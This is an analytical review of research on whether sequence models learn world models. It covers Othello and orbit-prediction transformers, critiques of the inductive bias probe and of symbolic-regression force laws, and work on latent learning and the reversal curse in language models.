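Random labels are an artificial task, so Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks on three simple functions of the board. "Majority Tiles" is whether black or white has more discs, "Board Balance" is whether black has more discs in the top half than in the bottom, and "Edge Balance" concerns black's discs along the edge. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first for the untrained network and then for the one trained on Othello moves.

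| Network | Majority Tiles | Board Balance | Edge Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 75.5, 79.2 | 80.6, 85.6 | 81.6, 96.4 |
| LSTM | 78.6, 90.1 | 86.4, 92.7 | 95.3, 98.2 |
| Transformer | 75.4, 95.6 | 85.5, 96.5 | 96.7, 99.6 |
| Mamba | 81.6, 93.7 | 88.8, 93.1 | 95.2, 98.9 |
| Mamba-2 | 82.1, 97.0 | 89.1, 97.6 | 96.9, 99.5 |

Training on moves helped in all 15 comparisons. It cut the transformer's error on Majority Tiles from 24.6% to 4.4%, although the untrained transformer had scored better than the trained one on the inductive bias probe. The networks learned something from predicting moves that was useful for questions about the board.

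Vafa and colleagues summarise each network's probe results as R-IB / (1 − D-IB). In their tables, networks with a higher ratio transferred worse. The correlation between the ratio and accuracy is about −0.48 for Majority Tiles, −0.65 for Board Balance and −0.96 for Edge Balance. They report these correlations without the minus signs, as 0.477, 0.653 and 0.960, and say that networks with better probe scores transfer better.

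Much of this is due to one network, the untrained RNN. Its D-IB is 0.990, so its R-IB is divided by 0.010 and its ratio is about 23, while the other nine ratios lie between 1.4 and 4.5. It is also by far the worst at Edge Balance, and without it the correlation for that task shrinks from −0.96 to about −0.43. The combined score used above is less sensitive to such extremes, and with it the three correlations range from roughly 0 to 0.3. With only ten networks, correlations that small are no evidence of a relationship in either direction. These data don't support the claim that the probe predicts transfer, which is the main reason to care about performance on random labels.

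### Comparing orbits with an oracle

Planets pose a new difficulty, because their positions and speeds vary continuously and two orbits almost never share exactly the same state. Vafa and colleagues therefore ask whether inputs with similar states get similar predictions. For two inputs x and x′, they define

Î(x, x′) = −min over h of E_D[ℓ(h(m̂_D(x)), m̂_D(x′))]

where E_D is the average over the small datasets, ℓ measures error, and h is a function that may convert one prediction into the other. In the orbit experiment, h leaves the prediction as it is and ℓ is the squared error, so Î is minus the average squared difference between the two predictions.

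How similar the predictions ought to be depends on the states and the tasks. To measure this, the researchers fit a second model, the oracle, to the same small datasets. The oracle receives the true state instead of the list of positions and is restricted to reasonable functions of that state. The researchers group pairs of inputs by how much the oracle's predictions differ, then average the network's differences within each group. Suppose the oracle's predictions for two orbits typically differ by 0.1. If the network's predictions also differ by about 0.1, and the differences continue to match for pairs that are further apart, the network extrapolates as though it had been given the state. Plotted against each other, the two sets of differences would lie along the diagonal. R-IB and D-IB are special cases of this comparison in which the outputs are binary, the number of states is finite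 and every function of the state is allowed.

The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. Each system has a sun and up to ten planets, and each training sequence lists 1,000 positions at intervals of a week or six months. The simulation ignores the planets' pull on one another. The network receives each coordinate as one of 7,000 bins and predicts the next position.

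The model predicted very well, with an R² above 0.9999 on new solar systems. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that a planet stays where it is.

In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. For the probe, the researchers made 100 datasets of 100 examples each, in which the answer was a weighted sum of these quantities. The network's results were far from matching the oracle's, whether the oracle was a linear model or a small neural network. After fine-tuning, the network often made similar predictions for orbits with very different states and different predictions for orbits with nearly identical states.

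Two variations gave nearly the same result. One used 10 million systems, each with two bodies of comparable mass, which makes the effect of each mass easier to see. In the other, the network received two labelled points from every orbit and was tested only on the rest of that orbit. Since the masses don't change along an orbit, the network no longer had to infer them for a system it had never seen.

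### A different law for every sample

In the most widely quoted part of the experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the network to predict the force between a planet and its sun. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers used the orbits of the eight planets in our solar system and supplied the true force at 1% of the points. The network predicted the force at the other points poorly, in both size and direction. An oracle predicted these forces well by averaging the known forces at the two nearest states, so 1% of the forces was enough for a model that had the state.

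They then fine-tuned the network to predict only the size of the force, using 9,000 two-body systems and two points from each of 1,000 test systems. To express its predictions as a law, they used symbolic regression, which searches combinations of simple operations for a formula that fits the data. They ran it on five random samples of 1,000 predictions and called each sample a galaxy.

| Sample | Formula for the force |
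|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² |
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

The same search recovered the correct law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample, and they call what it has learned piecemeal heuristics.

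The experiment clearly shows that the fine-tuned network doesn't follow Newton's law, but it gives much less support to the idea that the network follows several other laws. The five galaxies are random samples from the same set of the network's predictions, so they don't differ systematically. If the network had used one rule for heavy suns and another for light ones, every sample would contain the same mixture. Because the search found five unrelated formulas in these samples, it probably fitted noise in the predictions and failed to find any formula that describes them. Three of the five formulas don't include distance. The researchers don't report how closely each formula fits, which would help settle this. In the two-body variation, the search returned m₁ × 1/exp(r), which is also wrong but does grow with one mass and fall with distance.

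Why the network failed is a separate question. *From Kepler to Newton*, a 2026 paper on the same kind of data, treats it as open.

### The same question for language models

Newton's law appears many times in the text language models are trained on, so one might expect them to do better. Vafa and colleagues tried three reasoning models that were current in mid-2025 (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro). They couldn't fine-tune these models, so they put the examples in the prompt. In each prompt, they listed 450 positions of a planet around its sun and the size of the force at ten of them, and asked for the other values. They called the values "outcomes" and didn't mention force.

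Most of the predictions were poor. Symbolic regression gave a force proportional to m₁ for o3 and Gemini, and to 1/(m₂ − 0.50) for Claude. These formulas are simpler than those for the orbit network, but Vafa and colleagues warn that this may only reflect the smaller experiment. It covered five solar systems, with only five values of each mass, so a formula that sorts the systems roughly by size can fit quite well even if it ignores distance.

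The test measures something narrower than knowledge of physics, because the model has to recognise unlabelled numbers as forces. This is difficult with ten numbers that vary by a few per cent along a slow orbit. A person who knew Newton's law might simply draw a smooth curve through the ten points. Newer models have also replaced the three tested, so these results are a poor guide to what language models can do now.

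### How the edits can succeed while this query fails

The Othello results seem to contradict each other. Li, Hopkins and colleagues edited Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board, and the network's predicted moves changed to fit the new board almost perfectly. But when Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned similar networks on labels that depended on the board, the networks hardly used it. The two groups trained separate networks, but both groups' networks predict legal moves almost without error, so differences between the networks probably don't fully explain the conflict.

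An edit supplies the board, so it tests whether the network can get from the board to its predictions, but not whether it can work out the board from the moves. The fine-tuning query depends on both. If the network makes different mistakes about the board after two different orders of play, its predictions for those games may differ even though the true board is the same, which would lower R-IB. Beckmann and colleagues found something like this in the taxi network, which had a good map but sometimes misjudged the taxi's location.

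Even a network that represents the board perfectly might not use that representation for the new task. Fine-tuning adjusts whatever weights reduce the error fastest, and 100 random labels can be fitted from many features, such as the last move, the number of moves or which squares are full. The last layers may also be a poor place to look for the board, since Hazineh and colleagues' edits had no effect there. A new task learned from those layers would mostly rely on whatever information remains after the network has used what the source task requires.

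So the edits show that a network can use a board to choose legal moves, and the probe shows that it doesn't automatically use the same board when it learns something else. These results are compatible, but the probe can't distinguish a network without a good board from one that has a good board and learns the new labels some other way.

### The "bag of heuristics" reading

Vafa and colleagues favour the explanation that the network has no coherent representation of the board to use. They cite two studies from 2024, one by jylin04 and colleagues on an Othello network and one by Nikankin and colleagues on arithmetic in language models. Both found a "bag of heuristics", meaning many narrow rules that each cover some cases, instead of one general procedure. In Othello, one such rule might be that if black has just played on a certain square and the neighbouring square is full, the neighbouring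 disc is now black. This rule is often right, and a network with enough rules like it could predict moves almost perfectly in ordinary games and still not represent the board reliably in unusual ones.

However, rules of this sort are not always a sign of shallow learning. A move in Othello is legal if it traps discs in at least one direction. There are 960 patterns to check, counting every square a player might fill, every direction and every possible number of trapped discs, and a network that checked them all would be applying the exact rule. The step from board to moves is therefore naturally a collection of small rules. The heuristics interpretation is more interesting for the step from moves to board, where a disc's colour can depend on a long chain of earlier captures and no short list of local rules is sufficient. The edits skip that step, so they could succeed even if the network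 uses heuristics for it.

If a network has learned rules that work only in ordinary games, it should make more errors in unusual ones. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) reports this effect in chess. The researchers chose sequences of legal moves to try to make networks predict illegal ones. Networks trained on large collections of real games at first seemed surprisingly good at avoiding illegal moves. The researchers then began each game with 10, 20 or 30 random legal moves per player, and their attacks succeeded significantly more often the further the starting position was from ordinary play. They conclude that the networks had not learned the true rules. However, the networks may have learned how pieces move but lost track of where some pieces were after such a strange opening. Reading out the network's representation of the board just before each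 illegal move could distinguish these explanations. If the network had the right rules but the wrong board, its move would be legal on the board it represented.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) explains the merging of states without appealing to crude rules. Some squares don't affect which moves are currently legal, so their contents don't help with the next prediction. Training can still teach a network to represent them in two indirect ways. The network may compute something now because a later prediction will use it, which the paper calls pre-caching. The network also uses the same weights at every step of the game, so a feature that is useful at one step also appears at others. The paper attributes OthelloGPT's representation of the whole board to these two effects. It attributes the bias towards merging boards with the same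 legal moves to the direct part of the training signal, which reinforces only what helps with the current prediction. On this account, a network can represent the whole board and still give more weight to the squares that matter now. The partial merging that Vafa and colleagues measured fits this account better than it fits a network with no representation of the board.

Other evidence suggests that the networks represent the rules as well as the board. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) divided illegal Othello moves into three kinds: playing on a full square, failing to trap a disc and moving out of turn. Linear readouts of OthelloGPT's activations separated legal moves from illegal ones and distinguished the three kinds. This counts against only the crudest version of the heuristics reading, in which the network has just learned which moves tend to follow which. Such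 a network would be unlikely to separate illegal moves by the rule they break, but a large enough set of local heuristics might do so, because a full square and a missing trap would trigger different heuristics.

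## Did the orbit test fail because of the network or because of the query?

Vafa and colleagues' orbit network predicted planets' positions almost perfectly, but after fine-tuning it predicted forces badly. The network may never have learned the state. It could also have learned the state in a form that makes forces hard to compute, or fine-tuning could have damaged what it had learned. Some of the queries may also have depended on a quantity that no network could infer from an orbit.

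### Bins and the map of space

*From Kepler to Newton* traces the problem to the network's input. The network receives each coordinate as one of 7,000 bins, which cover the range from −50 to 50 AU. (One AU, or astronomical unit, is the Earth's average distance from the sun.) Each bin starts with a random embedding of 768 numbers, so the network has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

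The Stanford group took the trained network that Vafa and colleagues had released and fitted a linear readout from each bin's embedding to its true coordinate. R² was about 0.86 for both x and y. A circular orbit kept its rough shape under this readout, but the points within each quarter of the circle scattered into a cloud. The group argues that a network without an accurate map can't compute distances, and so can't compute gravity.

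But that argument would also rule out the network's accurate predictions. For bins spread evenly over 100 AU, an R² of 0.86 means a typical error of about 11 AU, twice Jupiter's distance from the sun. A network that misplaced planets by that much could not predict their next positions with an R² above 0.9999. It must have finer information about position than this readout recovers, perhaps in later layers. The Stanford researchers acknowledge that the map might exist in a nonlinear form, but for this network they tested only the embeddings.

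They then studied when such a map appears, using small transformers trained on sine waves, a one-dimensional stand-in for orbits. With V bins and D training positions, the error of the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

With twice as many bins, the network therefore needs about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map. Embeddings longer than about eight numbers gave no further improvement. But the formula doesn't explain the 0.86, because it predicts an almost perfect map with 7,000 bins and 20 billion tokens. The group found that progress slowed sharply in larger runs with 7,000 bins and up to 100 million positions, so the formula fails well below the original network's scale. It remains unclear why that network's map is so poor.

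Continuous inputs avoid the problem, since the network receives each coordinate as a number. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. The Stanford group thinks the likely reason is that small errors accumulate when a network uses its own predictions as inputs. Given 50 true positions, a network trained on exact coordinates often predicted that the planet would fall into the sun or fly off to infinity within the next 50. Bins limit this drift because every prediction must be one of a fixed set of values.

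To address this, the group added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to cope with slightly wrong histories. With a well-chosen amount of noise, continuous inputs beat bins at every amount of data they tried. Without noise, continuous inputs could lose to the best choice of bins when data was plentiful, which fits the earlier finding.

### Two routes to the same acceleration

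Better inputs alone did not give the network an accurate, easily readable force. How much that matters depends on the physics. A planet's acceleration, which is the force on it divided by its mass, can be found from its orbit in two ways.

Newton's way is local. It needs three successive positions, r₋, r₀ and r₊, separated by a time Δt:

acceleration ≈ (r₊ − 2r₀ + r₋) / Δt²

This is the difference between the latest step and the one before it. A planet moving in a straight line at constant speed would take two equal steps, so the difference would be zero.

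On a circular orbit with a radius of 1 AU and a period of 1 year, the Earth turns through 0.1204 radians in a week, so weekly positions have a Δt of 0.01916 years. If the middle position is (1, 0), the other two are (0.99276, −0.12013) and (0.99276, 0.12013). Adding these two and subtracting twice the middle position gives 2 × 0.99276 − 2 = −0.01448 AU in the first coordinate and zero in the second. Dividing by Δt² gives an acceleration of about −39.4 AU per year squared, where the minus sign means it points towards the sun.

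Kepler's way uses the whole orbit. Let a be the ellipse's semi-major axis, which is half its longest diameter, and T the period. In Newton's terms, Kepler's third law says that GM = 4π²a³/T², where G is the gravitational constant and M is the sun's mass. The acceleration at distance r is therefore

GM/r² = 4π²a³ / (T²r²)

For the Earth, a, T and r are all 1, so the acceleration is 4π², or about 39.5. The two answers are within about 0.1% of each other, and shorter steps would reduce the difference.

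A network that fits ellipses can hold everything it needs to compute acceleration. For an orbit in a plane, Newton's description uses two numbers for position, two for velocity and one for the sun's mass. Kepler's uses the ellipse's size, elongation and orientation, the period, and the planet's place on the ellipse. Each set of five numbers determines the other, so states that differ in one description also differ in the other.

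The version of the inductive bias probe used for the walker and Othello checks only whether two inputs share a state, so it would give a perfect Keplerian network and a perfect Newtonian one the same score. The orbit version compares degrees of similarity, and its tasks were weighted sums of positions, velocities and masses. Those tasks are simple in Newton's variables but often complicated in Kepler's, so a network could do badly on them because it organises the same information differently.

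The original inputs also made Newton's way impractical for many orbits. Each bin is 0.0143 AU wide, and the difference calculated above for the Earth is 0.0145 AU. Rounding the three positions to bins can change that difference by up to two bins, so three positions a week apart are almost useless for calculating the Earth's acceleration. At six-month intervals, which half of the sequences used, the Earth jumps from one side of the sun to the other, and the formula gives 16 instead of 39.5. A network can do much better by combining many positions, as someone fitting an ellipse would.

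### What the readouts found at each context length

The Stanford group tested whether the number of past positions available to the network, its context length, affects which description it uses. They trained transformers on continuous coordinates from simulated elliptical orbits and fitted linear readouts throughout each network. These are the approximate R² scores from the best layer:

| Context length | Force | Ellipse |
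|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 positions | 0.9 | 0.998 |

The force readouts covered the force's size and two components. The ellipse readouts covered the lengths of the ellipse's two axes and the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector, which points towards the planet's closest approach to the sun and is longer for more elongated orbits. The scores changed gradually between the shortest and longest contexts. The researchers call the short-context network Newtonian and the long-context one Keplerian. Longer contexts also gave more accurate predictions, which the researchers attribute to the ellipse method being less sensitive to noise.

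The short-context result is less surprising once the formula for acceleration is rearranged to give the next position:

r₊ ≈ 2r₀ − r₋ + acceleration × Δt²

The first two terms are a weighted sum of the network's two inputs, so the acceleration is the only difficult part to predict. With a context of 2, the network is therefore trained almost directly on the force.

The same fix would not work on Vafa and colleagues' data. In the Stanford simulation, GM is always 1, so a planet's position alone determines its acceleration. In the original data, the suns range from 0.5 to 5 solar masses, so the network would need at least three positions to infer the sun's mass.

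The Stanford simulation also used a single time interval and had no planet masses, so its "force" is acceleration. *From Kepler to Newton* reports no readouts of force or ellipse parameters from untrained networks, which makes the scores of 0.9 hard to judge. The force always points from the planet to the sun, so its components partly follow the input coordinates, and a readout might score well from those alone. Most importantly for this dispute, the group never fine-tuned its networks on force, so nobody knows whether the Newtonian network would pass the query that the original network failed, or whether the Keplerian one would fail it.

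### Could the network have known the planet's mass?

Even with a planet's exact acceleration, a network needs the planet's mass to compute the force, and that mass is almost impossible to infer from an orbit. In the exact form of Kepler's third law, the period depends on the combined mass of the sun and the planet. Vafa and colleagues drew planet masses from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³ solar masses, so even the heaviest planet around the lightest sun changes the period by only 0.1%.

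Astronomers can also infer a planet's mass from its pull on other planets, but the simulation left that out. The sun's wobble would be another clue, but the researchers describe it as negligible. For Jupiter it would be about 0.005 AU, a third of a bin. The oracle, unlike the network, received the masses as part of the state.

Nobody seems to have published this objection. Vafa and colleagues come closest when they remark that seeing part of each test orbit should help the network with constants such as masses. How much the objection matters varies between their tests:

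| Test | Does the answer depend on the planet's mass? | Could the network infer the mass? |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sums of the state | Barely | No |
| Force vectors for the eight planets | No | Not needed |
| Size of the force in 10,000 systems | Yes, by a factor of up to 10,000 | Only from the labels |
| Size of the force between two similar bodies | Yes, by a factor of up to 100 | Yes, from how both bodies move |

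The researchers drew the weights for all quantities in the weighted sums from the same distribution. A mass of at most 0.001 therefore adds very little to a sum that includes distances of many AU, unless they rescaled the quantities first. They describe no such step in their appendix.

For the force vectors, they divided every force along an orbit by the largest force on that orbit. The planet's mass multiplies all of these forces equally, so it cancels and can't be the reason the network still predicted the vectors poorly.

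The objection is strongest for the size of the force, where they did no such rescaling. Two planets could follow nearly the same orbit under forces that differ by a factor of 10,000. The two labelled points from each test orbit contain the missing information: if the force is F₁ at distance r₁, it is F₁(r₁/r)² at distance r. But the network doesn't receive these labels as input when it makes a prediction. It has to store them in its weights during fine-tuning, along with labels from 9,000 other systems, and so learn a separate constant for each of 1,000 orbits. The oracle can look up the nearest labelled states.

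Even so, the missing mass doesn't explain the formulas that symbolic regression found. Suppose a network had learned the law of gravity perfectly but had no information about m₁, the planet's mass. To minimise squared error, it would use the average planet mass, so its predictions would be proportional to m₂/r², where m₂ is the sun's mass. Symbolic regression should then have found m₂/r², which is incomplete but recognisable, yet it found nothing like it. The unknown masses would have made learning harder, though, because their standard deviation is about 1.9 times their mean, and that variation acts like noise in the labels.

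The published formulas also behave oddly for the simulated masses. If m₁ is in solar masses, Galaxy 2's cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) equals 0.5403 for every planet, so the formula is a constant. Galaxy 4's formula contains sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁), where 1/m₁ ranges from a thousand to ten million, so tiny changes in mass change the sine almost at random. Both formulas add to the suspicion that the search was fitting noise.

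The experiment with two similar bodies is the best evidence against the objection. Both bodies circle a common centre, and the lighter one stays proportionally further from it, so their distances give the ratio of the masses. Kepler's third law gives the sum. A network given both bodies' positions could work out both masses, yet this one also did badly. The test does have a weakness, though, because many sequences must have covered only a small part of an orbit. The two bodies together had at most 0.02 solar masses, compared with at least 0.5 for a sun in the main experiment, so an orbit of the same size took at least five times as long.

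### Both queries on one network

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure to the fine-tuning. They applied both kinds of query to a transformer of the original size that had learned to predict orbits. The table gives the results for force vectors on 50 sets of test systems outside the training range.

| Method | Correlation with true force | Average error (%) |
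|---|---|---|
| Linear readout of the raw input | 0.45 | 65.2 |
| Linear readout of the frozen network | 0.91 | 24.5 |
| Small nonlinear readout of the frozen network | 0.88 | 22.5 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5 |

The fully fine-tuned network's predictions for Jupiter had a correlation of about −0.9 with the true force, as though the sun were pushing the planet away. The frozen readout did much better on most planets, but its correlation was only about 0.4 for Venus and its error was about 70% for Uranus.

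Internò and colleagues think that fine-tuning overwrote the physics the network had learned. All the fine-tuning examples had a sun of the same mass, and the network adapted to that narrow set. Among the neurons whose weights changed most, the best correlations with the planet's speed and distance fell by about 0.15, while the correlation with mass hardly changed. They call this erasure, but a fall of 0.15 seems more like partial damage.

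The comparison is also uneven. Their readout had 10,000 training examples, apparently from the wide range of systems on which the network had trained. For fine-tuning, they copied the narrow data of Vafa and colleagues, which had only about 80 labelled points. They also list a learning rate of 0.001, five times the rate that worked best for Vafa and colleagues and twice the highest that team tried. A higher learning rate overwrites more of what a network has already learned. The gap between 0.91 and 0.05 could therefore come from the data or the learning rate, and fine-tuning on the readout's examples at a lower rate might close much of it.

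The 0.91 also has problems. Internò and colleagues chose the layer that performed best on the test systems, which inflates the result, and they did not try the readout on an untrained network. Their claim to have recovered the inverse-square law is even weaker. The best formula from their readout adds a sine term to 0.1/r², and the simplest one, 1/(1/r + 1.16), has the force increasing with distance.

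Still, the readout suggests that the network had some usable information about force. Its correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R² of at most 0.83, which roughly agrees with *From Kepler to Newton*, where the Stanford group's long-context network scored about 0.9 on a simpler version of the problem. Both linear readouts recovered the force only approximately, as one might expect if the networks mainly organised orbits in some other way.

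### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A decisive test would apply both queries to the original networks, with their 7,000 bins, and to continuous-input networks with short and long contexts. All of them would train on the same orbits, with suns of different masses, and each would need an untrained copy for comparison. The short context would have to be three positions instead of two. With three positions, acceleration is nearly a weighted sum of the network's inputs, so a linear readout might succeed even on the untrained copy. The fine-tuning results would therefore matter more.

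The readout and the fine-tuned network should get the same labels from the same systems, and the experimenter should choose the learning rate using separate data. The test should use three targets: the size of the force; the acceleration, which doesn't depend on the planet's mass; and a property of the ellipse, such as its semi-major axis. The explanations then predict different results.

| Cause of the original failure | Expected readout results | Expected fine-tuning results |
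|---|---|---|
| The network with bins never learned the state | Poor at every layer of that network, even with many labels | Poor for that network, better for those with continuous inputs |
| The network learned ellipses | Better for the semi-major axis than for acceleration | Good for the semi-major axis and poor for acceleration, especially with long contexts |
| Fine-tuning damaged the network | Good with the same few labels | Poor when all layers change, better when only the last one does |
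| The planet's mass was unknown | Good for acceleration, poor for force | Good for acceleration, poor for force |

More than one of these explanations could be true. The existing readouts already count against the first, and the failure on rescaled force vectors shows that the last can't fully explain the result. The ellipse explanation is the least tested. A small experiment could check it by fine-tuning the Stanford group's long-context network on a few values of the semi-major axis, then doing the same with acceleration. If the network is Keplerian, it should need far fewer examples to learn the axis than to learn acceleration.

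## Why does knowledge learned through one task often fail to serve another?

In the walker and Othello tests, the input contained everything the network needed, because a list of moves determines the walker's position or the state of the board. Other queries depend on a fact that appeared only in training, such as where the water is in a particular maze or who taught whom. A network can fail such a query because it lacks a general skill, such as turning "A taught B" into "B's teacher was A". It can also fail when it has the skill and has learned the fact, but can't retrieve the fact for a different task.

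### Rats that learned without a reward

Psychologists first studied this problem in animals. In 1929, H. C. Blodgett let rats explore mazes without food. When he later added food, their performance improved abruptly, as though they had been learning the layout all along. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) recounts related experiments in which rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water they passed. When the experimenters later put them back in the maze hungry or thirsty, the rats rushed to the right place. Latent learning is learning something irrelevant to the current task but useful for a later one.

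These results were hard to explain with theories in which learning consists of rewards strengthening the link between a situation and an action. Without rewards, no link would have been strengthened, so the rats should have started from scratch when the food appeared. Edward Tolman, who extended Blodgett's work and discussed it in a 1948 article, argued that the rats had formed a "cognitive map" of the maze.

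The sudden improvement is good evidence that the rats had learned something about that particular maze. It is weaker evidence that they had formed a map, since a rat that remembered only which passage leads to which could also improve suddenly. Either way, the rats already knew how to run, turn and look for food. Exploring taught them facts about one place, which they could later use for a goal they hadn't had while exploring.

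### What a training example stores

Lampinen and colleagues claim that neural networks mostly lack this ability. In their formal sketch, x is the input, t is a cue that specifies a task, and f(x, t) is the right answer. The network trains on sequences [x, t, f(x, t)] and learns to reproduce each one in full, so it can't ignore part of x. It also learns a second task, t′, from other examples.

Several inputs can have the same right answer, and one of them may be an empty input, x′. The answer to "Who taught Aristotle?" is the same whether or not a page about Plato is in view. Lampinen and colleagues claim that training on x with task t does not, in general, enable the network to answer t′ from x′ later. They expect this to hold even if the network could answer t′ with x in view, and even if it would have predicted t′ as a likely question about x. Their example has four cases:

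| Text in view | Question | What success requires | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Plato taught Aristotle" | Who did Plato teach? | Reading the answer or recalling it | Succeeds |
| None | Who did Plato teach? | Recalling the fact as trained | Succeeds |
| "Plato taught Aristotle" | Who taught Aristotle? | The skill of reversing | Succeeds |
| None | Who taught Aristotle? | Both the skill and the fact | Fails |

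Knowledge learned through one task probably often fails to serve another because each training step makes the right words more likely after the words that came before them. Training on "Plato taught Aristotle" makes "Aristotle" more likely after "Plato taught", but it does not directly make "Plato" more likely after "Who taught Aristotle?". Training on more tasks forces a network to keep finer distinctions, but only for the questions it must answer in training.

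Lampinen and colleagues accept that a network trained on enough examples of a task usually learns a skill it can apply to new inputs, and they expect simple associations to carry over too. They don't specify how different two tasks must be before a fact fails to carry over, so their sketch can't be used to predict every case.

### Reversals, codebooks and mazes

To test the claim, the researchers trained transformers from scratch on invented facts about 1,000 entities. The facts used 20 relations, each with its own reverse, such as "contains" and "subset of". The training data included all 20,000 facts in the forward direction and 19,800 of them in reverse. One document in eight stated a fact both ways. The transformers then had to produce the 200 missing reversals.

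The networks recalled the forward versions of those 200 facts, and they could reverse a fact when it was shown to them. But they scored close to zero on the missing reversals. They had seen thousands of examples of how to reverse each kind of relation, so a lack of the general skill can't explain the failure.

A second experiment used 4,096 codebooks, each assigning an output symbol to each of 40 input symbols. Some training documents listed a codebook's definition, some used it to encode a message, and some did both. For certain codebooks, some symbols appeared in the definitions but never in the messages. After training, the networks could reproduce these definitions. They could also encode messages made of the omitted symbols when given the definition, but without it they again scored close to zero.

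The third experiment was modelled on the rat experiments. An agent moved through a maze of small rooms, where it could see only the 5 × 5 squares around it, and had to find a named object. Each maze held 20 objects, but the agent trained to reach only 15 of them. It passed the other five many times on the way. In one version it learned from rewards in 3,072 mazes, and in another it learned to imitate the best routes in 100 mazes. Both versions were much worse at reaching the five new goals than the 15 familiar ones, even when the tests on familiar goals began from new places. They still reached the new goals sometimes, because an agent can find an object by wandering.

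### Putting the old experience back in view

If a network can use a fact in its input but not one stored in its weights, an obvious remedy is to put the fact back in the input. Lampinen and colleagues compare this to episodic memory, the memory of particular experiences. The hippocampus and nearby brain regions support this kind of memory, and damage to them impairs latent learning in some animal experiments but not in others.

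Researchers built an "oracle" that added at least one relevant training document to the network's input, usually among irrelevant ones. Networks that had this help during both training and testing did very well on the missing reversals and the omitted symbols. Irrelevant documents alone did not help, and neither did training on larger batches without retrieval.

The third row of the Plato table already implies something close to this result. The network already has the skill, so its success when the oracle supplies the fact confirms that the fact was the missing part. The researchers chose the relevant documents themselves, so the result does not solve the practical problem of finding the right document among millions.

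A network also has to learn during training how to use a document in view. When the researchers removed the training documents that state a fact in both directions, the network with the oracle scored only about 12% on the missing reversals. When they made a similar change to the codebooks, it scored about 6%. Both networks still received the facts they needed, so they failed mostly because they had not learned how to use them.

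In the mazes, the oracle clearly improved results, but the new goals remained much harder than the familiar ones. The imitation version also got a good deal of help. The researchers found that they had to retrieve old routes that started at or near the agent's position, as well as ones that involved the right object. Such a route may nearly show the way.

### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues named the best-known failure of this type in language models in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 invented facts that put the name first ("Daphne Barrington is the director of...") and 30 that put the description first, with 30 paraphrases of each fact.

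| Order in training | Accuracy, same order (%) | Accuracy, reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

On the reversed questions, which gave a description and asked for the name, the model assigned the right name no higher a probability than a random one. Adding other facts in both orders to the training data didn't help, nor did using a larger dataset. But models could reverse the forward statement when it was in the prompt, so here too they had the skill.

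Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about 1,000 celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when asked about the parents it had named, it could identify the celebrity child only 33% of the time. This evidence is less direct because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training text, and because the test used only parents that GPT-4 had named.

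A reversed statement must also follow from the original fact. "Plato taught Aristotle" implies "Aristotle's teacher was Plato", but not "Aristotle taught Plato", which is false. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines the task by the appropriate inverse relation, because a model that swapped the names in every sentence would be making a different mistake.

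Later work traces most of the problem to the order in which models learn to predict words. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model with a different training objective from Llama's, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on text in both directions, keeping names intact, which greatly improved their performance on reversals. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) uses controlled data to separate word order from meaning. It concludes that models understand inverse relations and that exposure to both orders largely removes the gap.

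These remedies work partly by turning the query task into a training task. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) compared methods that hide words anywhere in a sentence and train the model to fill them in. Reversal succeeded only when training explicitly required the model to predict the entity that answers the reversed question. Their readouts and comparisons of internal representations suggest that the models stored the two directions as separate entries. If so, a model can answer both questions without storing a single fact that it uses for both.

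*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible exception. Its new mix of training data raised a model with a billion weights from near zero to 50% on reversals. No published work seems to test the largest current models on reversals. Those models might also get around the problem by reasoning in steps. A model that can't recall a woman's son directly could list likely candidates and check whether she is the mother of each. That would give the right answer, but the fact would still be stored in only one direction.

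### Facts inferred from scattered hints

Some language models do carry facts from one task to another. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) replaced the names of five well-known cities with code names such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to predict distances and compass directions between them and other cities. Every known city in the training data was at least 2,000 kilometres from the code-named one, and the researchers added noise to the distances. No single example revealed that City 50337 was Paris, and no training question asked about its name, country or food.

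After about 5,000 examples per hidden city, the model could name the city 56% of the time. When asked to pick the local food from a list where the other foods came from neighbouring countries, it gave the right answer a probability of 57%. Since none of this information was in the prompt, the model must have learned the city's identity from the distance task and used it to answer these questions.

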